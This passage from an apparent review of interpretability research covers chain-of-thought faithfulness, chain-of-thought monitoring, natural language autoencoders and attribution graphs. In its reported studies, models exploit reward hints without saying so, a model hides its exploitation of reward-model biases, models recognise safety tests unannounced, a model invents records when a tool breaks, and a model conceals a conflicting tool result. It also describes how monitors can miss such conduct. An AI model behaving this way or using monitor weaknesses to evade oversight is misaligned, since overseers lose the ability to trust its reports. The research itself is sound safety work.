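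Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although raters agreed fairly well with each other (0.388). Training models on human approval may therefore make explanations more convincing without making them more informative about the model.

Precision can be high even when the explanation doesn't help, because an observer might guess the answers to the new questions just as well without it. Most people know that penguins can't fly, for example, and expect a good model to know it too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the same observer make predictions twice, first with only the original question and answer, then with the explanation added. If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has added five percentage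 points.

Even a large gain shows only behavioural faithfulness, which the description that fitted both pocket calculators also had. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the original explanation was false. GPT-4 may have used the fact about pork to answer the sandwich question and answered the pork belly question in some other way. In that case, the explanation was right about one answer but didn't generalise.

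### Monitoring without a complete account

Developers also read chains of thought, usually with another model's help, to catch a system planning something harmful. Young describes the view that a chain of thought can be very informative for this purpose even if unfaithful, because it only has to correlate with the behaviour that matters. For example, a monitor can look for sabotage without knowing how the model multiplies numbers.

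A long task also offers many chances to catch misconduct. If each of ten harmful steps had an independent 25% chance of appearing in the text, at least one would appear 94% of the time. The omissions are unlikely to be independent, however, because models repeatedly leave out the same kinds of influence. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. At a 2% rate, even ten independent steps would give only an 18% chance of detection.

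A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring a model through its chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor this way than the previous model. This finding rests largely on tests in which the researchers instructed the model to evade the monitors.

The model's activations still contain some of what the text omits. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before a model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning outperformed it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues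 (2026) describe in words the model's internal activity at each token of the reasoning, then train a classifier on features of these descriptions to detect where the chain of thought becomes unfaithful.

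## Descriptions decoded from a network's activations

Researchers can also train one language model to describe another's activations in words. Pan and colleagues' LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles are also trained on broader tasks, such as recovering the text around an activation. Both methods need training questions with known answers. If a prompt tells a model to talk about quantum mechanics, for example, researchers can take an activation from that conversation, ask what the model will talk about and check the answer against the prompt. They can't check answers this way for the questions they most want to ask, such as whether a model has recognised that it is in a test, so they have to hope that the training generalises to those questions.

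The wording of a question can also influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated reason about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better ones may make fewer such errors.

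### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) at Anthropic. It does not need known answers, because it checks each description against the activation. The NLA consists of two language models, both made from the target model whose activations it describes.

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the target. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer writes four or five short fragments of text. The reconstructor contains only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map then turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.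 Training minimises the squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate. The program first scales every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction counts. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

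An exact copy of the target writes nonsense at first because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text cut off at random points and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are Claude's guesses from the text alone, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

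The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with smaller errors more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

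This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To discourage this, training also penalises the KL divergence between the verbalizer's next-word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Gibberish is very unlikely under those earlier probabilities, so writing it carries a high penalty.

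The verbalizer could also copy the text the target read. Some descriptions quote from it, but they can't contain all of it, because they are under 500 tokens and the training passages are longer.

The method requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing one activation means generating about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

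### Whether the text follows the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores rose over training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five tests. The higher scores are therefore evidence that the descriptions become more informative, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the input would miss.

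The researchers looked for a private code by changing the wording of the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French had little effect, and the effect didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE considerably, but this also removes information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When another model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would if the description were replaced with one of a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the two halves of the NLA rely somewhat on word order. About one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing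 in the text showed which ones.

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might write something plausible while making little use of the activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide good evidence against this. They gave verbalizers for four open models vectors that no text had produced, such as the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". Between 80% and 87% of the descriptions contained the word that completed the analogy, here "queen", and they almost never contained the subtracted word. The added word alone doesn't explain this, because in analogies where its activation never produced the target word, the combined vector still did 77–82% of the time. These figures are for activations at the word itself, and results at later positions were weaker in the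 smaller models.

### Editing a description to change the output

Researchers can test whether a description correctly states what an activation does by editing the description and using the reconstructor to turn the edit into an intervention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits, before the model had written any of that line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ between them to the real activation:

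h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the push. When it was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. By the researchers' count, the intervention succeeded about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter version replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The replacement may therefore have failed in Opus because the plan has more effect at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

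The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply make the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every reply was still a number. However, the model's behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

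### A prediction about the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

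The descriptions portrayed the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction, because the search could have found nothing. It shows that the descriptions led to the right cause, but it doesn't show that every statement in them about the user accurately described the computation.

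In another test, the researchers knew the cause of the model's behaviour because they had planted it. The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training data included an invented academic paper on the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to an NLA were able to trace the behaviour to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

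The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so some of its statements about reward models might have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models, and earlier research hadn't found a feature for reward-model bias at that layer either.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

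Many safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would with ordinary users. Developers therefore want to know when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and in one transcript its reasoning didn't mention a test. But the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

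Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not verify directly whether the model had recognised the test, so they changed the conditions in three ways and checked whether the NLA's measure moved as expected. For each transcript, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. They counted the model as aware of the test if any description referred to one.

The researchers first compared tests with ordinary use. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged over 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The researchers then steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations. Finally, they rewrote the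 prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The percentages themselves mean little. A transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so if each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning one by mistake, about 40% of transcripts would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own text did, and descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of testing often omitted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

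Šekrst and Geld point out that all three manipulations also change other things. An activation that represents an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way. The experiments are good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that the difference is the model's belief that it is in a test.

### What the descriptions get wrong

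NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the input or the activation. For example, when the target processed a text about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and repetition, and check anything important by another method.

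Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text given to the target model. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description of a Qwen model's activation gave it as Kristopher Ellis and then included two other names.

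The same descriptions held a lot of correct information. Given only a description, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Some claims may also have counted as unsupported because the preceding text didn't state them, even though they correctly described what the target model was about to predict.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different target models and judges, which may explain the disagreement, but neither found that better reconstruction reduces confabulation.

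A false detail can improve the score because the loss compares vectors and doesn't check whether claims are true. Suppose the activation is (1, −0.1), where the first number represents Korean royal history and the second a particular king. The reconstructor turns the vague description "a historical text" into (0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. It turns a description that names the wrong king into (0.9, 0.3), with an error of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Training will favour the second description, because a Korean king's name conveys the right subject even though he isn't in the text.

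### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to reconstruction as a criterion because a text can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. The score would then stay the same if the second were missing, or if it said that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on whether it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, not on whether it is true.

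Readers who see only the publicity for natural language autoencoders might trust the descriptions too much. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts". A regulator might treat a description as the model's testimony, or treat the absence of any suspicious statement as proof of innocence.

The interventions partly answer this objection. If the description at the line break had been wrong about the plan to write "rabbit", editing it would probably not have changed the rhyme in the expected way. Šekrst and Geld accept the results but argue that the evidence comes from the intervention rather than the reconstruction score, because a word that identified the same region of activation space but misdescribed its role would have scored just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the reward experiment as evidence that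 the NLA had captured the model's belief about the rewards. Šekrst and Geld are more cautious, suggesting that the added vector might instead work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalised.

This seems right about the criterion, but a description can still be useful if a separate experiment confirms it, however it was produced. Such experiments are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, and detecting these is the main reason for wanting such a tool.

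Denamganaï tested whether reconstruction distinguishes true accounts from false ones, using activations from 40 real conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each activation, Denamganaï assumed the NLA's description was true and compared it with up to eight alternatives. The NLA's reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the description whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation ranked first.

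When the rivals were descriptions of other activations, the original won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model write rivals that changed one, two or four claims but kept 96–98% of the words. One rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Against these rivals, the original won 56–64% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the rival had a single false claim, the original won 60.2% (95% confidence interval 47–73%), which is compatible with guessing.

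The angles between the vectors help to explain this. The reconstruction from the original description already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token to make a claim false moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, mostly neither toward nor away from the real activation, so the error increased by just 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase increased the error far more, by 1.78 degrees, even though it kept every claim true.

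The experiment depends heavily on the assumption that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims in the released NLA for the same target model were unsupported or contradicted, the highest share of the four. If the original claim was false too, there is no right answer to the comparison. If only a fifth of the altered claims were originally true, a scorer that always recognised a true claim and guessed between two false ones would favour the original in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of comparisons, about what Denamganaï found. So the win rate alone can't show that the reconstructor is insensitive to truth. The tiny angles are better evidence of this, since they don't depend on which claims were true.

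The descriptions can contain fine distinctions as well as general themes, even though the reconstruction score is a poor way to check a particular claim. Lek and colleagues gave a language model a question such as "Who lent the book?" together with a description of either "Alice lent Bob a book" or "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. A few hundred training steps raised this ratio to between three and eleven. Both experiments test only claims about what the target read, which anyone with the transcript could verify, and not claims about what the model plans.

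### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, called Flow-NLA, to address a weakness of the ordinary loss, which depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose activations point right, left, up or down with equal probability, each with a length of 1. The description "horizontal" rules out half of them. But if the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description doesn't lower the loss even though it is informative.

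In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. For example, if the true activation points right and the noise has moved the copy halfway towards up, the best guess without a description lies between right and up. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the guess moves to the right and the error falls. The verbalizer's reward adds up these reductions in error over many levels of noise.

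The table compares released NLAs, NLAs the researchers trained themselves in the ordinary way, and Flow-NLA. The last column counts faults such as unclear, contradictory or repetitive wording.

| Target model and method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification accuracy | True continuation picked | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% | 2.45 |
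| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7% | 79.7% | 97.6% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 96.6% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 77.8% | 84.2% | 96.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 81.3% | 77.5% | 96.0% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 95.4% | 0.75 |

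Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer false claims in every comparison and kept nearly all of the useful information, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The method mainly prevented the increase in false claims that ordinary training causes, leaving the rate close to its level after the warm start. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still doesn't check whether a claim is true. To make descriptions more accurate, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse texts.

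### Testing NLAs on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to what an auditor needs, using Qwen3-8B as the target. One set concerns knowledge that the model has but doesn't report well, which is a better test than asking for something any reader of the text could easily report. They asked Qwen to judge a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The test may not work for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

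Another test checked whether a judge could use the NLA's description to tell why a model made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the marked option, they removed the mark and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the mark had misled it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, it was simply mistaken. The judge had to decide which had happened, which depends on what the model would have done without the mark. In an earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description only had to include whether such marks were on correct options, which is a fact about the text.

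In a third test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen made up the missing information without disclosing it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, the judge found signs of fabrication only about 1% of the time. Results on dishonest transcripts varied too much between training runs to allow comparisons between versions of the method.

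Bazzani and Mossing then changed the NLA to receive activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 steps of training, they also used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Together these changes improved most of the scores, including the accuracy of claims about the text, but not the scores on the hint test or the test on authors' ages. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case a better description could not supply it.

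They also trained a version that can describe the average of up to 256 activations, so a long transcript needs fewer descriptions. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. Averaging 16 activations reduces a signal present at only one token to a sixteenth of its strength, but leaves a signal present at all 16 at full strength. Averaging therefore made it harder to find a secret word that the descriptions mentioned mostly at the start of an answer. It made invented information easier to find, until the averaged stretch became longer than the invented passage.

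Every score rose in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Such information may contribute too little to the reconstruction for the verbalizer to include it.

Quoting the text can also raise the FVE. One version of the NLA received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, and its longest quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, against 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA. Much of a high score could therefore come from copying, although the auditing scores weren't noticeably lower.

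When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims throughout training, false claims became rarer, but largely because the descriptions became vague. One called a text about a Korean language programme an "academic event or presentation announcement". Limiting the reward to the last 50 steps mostly avoided this, with the judge's vagueness rating rising only from 3.2 to 3.6. But the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so this training does not directly reward the accuracy of those claims.

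## Comparing explanations of the same computation

Researchers can check a claim about a model's inner state by explaining the same computation at another level and seeing whether the two explanations agree. For large language models, they usually compare the claim with an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another as the model produces a particular output.

### Building an attribution graph

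Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a readable replacement for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it reads what goes into a block of neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can do the neurons' job. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and of all later ones. For layer 3, the calculation is

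a₃ = J(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at layer 3, E₃ contains the weights that detect the features, and J sets any value below a threshold to zero. The result, a₃, lists each feature's activity. The predicted output of the neurons, ŷ₃, is the sum of contributions from the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. Training reduces the difference between predicted and real outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

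To explain a single prompt, the researchers add an error term to each layer for whatever the features failed to predict. They also fix the attention weights at their values in the original run. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, and the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

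If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only those that matter most to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

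Nobody can interpret the error terms. Fixing the attention weights also means that a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after "(B)" but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku 3.5, and the cases they describe come from that quarter.

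### From Dallas to Austin

One of these cases is the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for naming a capital together promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that operates alongside this two-step route.

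The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features, left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

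This is good evidence that the original model represents the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. It is weaker evidence for the particular features and arrows, because those belong to the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a replacement with no reconstruction error could use different mechanisms from the original. In one example, the model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". Transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features of the first layer. If the original model repeats this step layer after layer, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

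More general tests gave mixed results. The influence between two features in a graph predicted fairly well how much ablating one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The same change made in the replacement model and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged more and more in later layers.

Some of the agreement is also automatic. The intervention method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer can't contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a change to "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the step from city to state in a Llama model, which suggests that this step isn't just an artefact of replacement models.

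### How Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59

An addition problem shows how explanations at all three levels can compare. In the graph for 36 + 59, the model computes the answer along parallel routes. One route estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one.

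At the component level, the key feature on the last-digit route responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries instead of going straight to a feature for the sum. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose one responded to every pair that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions for those two pairs add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which don't make 5, so if both correct pairs exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must too.

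Labels are unusually easy to check here, because the researchers could record each feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These records exposed mistakes in labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had mislabeled a "6 + 9" feature as "sum ends in 5" because of what followed its activations in the examples. A "sum ends in 5" feature would also respond to 7 + 8.

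The "6 + 9" feature is also active in text with no plus sign, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the publication year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. A label such as "publication years" would fit this passage, but no one could have predicted that change from it.

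To get a written account, the researchers asked the model to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Yet when the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as when it was given the sum alone.

Ameisen and colleagues had tested the graph by reversing the activations of different groups of features in the bare sum:

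| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | Last-digit route suppressed, estimate mostly intact, answer 98 |
| Number ends in 9 | Last-digit route suppressed, estimate mostly intact, answer 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Estimate suppressed, last-digit route intact |
| "6 + 9" | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Answers spread over a wider range |

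The answer 98 alone doesn't rule out carrying. If the model had treated the 6 as another 9, carrying would also give 98, since 9 + 9 = 18 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer 91 has no neat explanation either, since doubling the 6 would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into these digits. The better evidence against carrying is that each route mostly keeps working when the other is suppressed. If the model carried, the tens digit would depend on the sum of the last digits, so suppressing the last-digit route should also disturb the tens digit.

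The interventions therefore support the parallel routes rather than the written account. The written account is roughly right about one part, since the model does use a stored result for 6 + 9, but no one has found evidence of carrying. The graph can't completely exclude carrying, because a carry could be hidden in the error terms, and the interventions were on the bare sum rather than the conversation.

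Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying the one, but it learned to add through training that favoured whatever produced the right answer. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to the answer. If the model had written out the column addition first, that text might have contributed, as written reasoning did for some tasks in the tests with altered chains of thought.

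### When the tool gave the wrong answer

In a case from Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, two methods produced the same account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also included an instruction to report results accurately.

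The researchers first read the text that a natural language autoencoder decoded from the model's activations. This text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. They then made an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's final answer drew more strongly on these features than on an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

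The decoded text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graph supports the claim about the earlier answer but doesn't test this interpretation.

The two methods are independent in one important way, since a statement invented by the verbalizer couldn't have influenced this graph. The graph's features came from a sparse autoencoder, and their effects were estimated from gradients. Šekrst and Geld require this kind of check, one that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training.

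However, both methods started from the same model's activations in the same conversation. The researchers also made the graph to test an account they had already read, so they knew what to look for. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while the question is what would happen if the earlier answer were absent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no intervention for this case. Šekrst and Geld argue, when discussing the Dallas example, that a graph is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model. By that standard, we have two hypotheses about the rigged tool case, and they agree. A direct test would suppress the "ends in 91" features on the original problem and check whether the model then reports 492.

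Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the levels more systematically, by scoring how well active sparse autoencoder features supported the decoded descriptions. They found strong agreement overall, despite confabulations in the descriptions. The measure is imprecise because features tend to represent broad concepts, while the descriptions contain specific claims. Agreement can therefore confirm a description's theme but not its details.

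### Several explanations that all fit

Even when an explanation passes every test, a different one might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A smaller network shows how two explanations can fit:

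h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, 2a + 2b − 1)

f = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs that are 1 | h₁ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We could say that h₁ detects "at least one input is 1" and h₂ detects "both are 1", so f is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. But if we count h₁ as on only when it reaches 2, and h₂ as on whenever it is above 0, then h₁ detects "both are 1" and h₂ detects "at least one input is 1", so f is on when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. Both explanations give the right output for every input.

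An intervention can distinguish these explanations. Suppose we run the network with one input on, but replace h₁ with its value from a run with both inputs on. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, so f stays on, counting anything above 0.5 as on. This is what should happen if h₁ means "at least one", because h₁ was on in both runs. If h₁ means "both", f should have switched off.

But interventions don't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues studied an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of it as a separate network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping activations always had the predicted effect. They found 159 such matches,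 including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that passed the swapping test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

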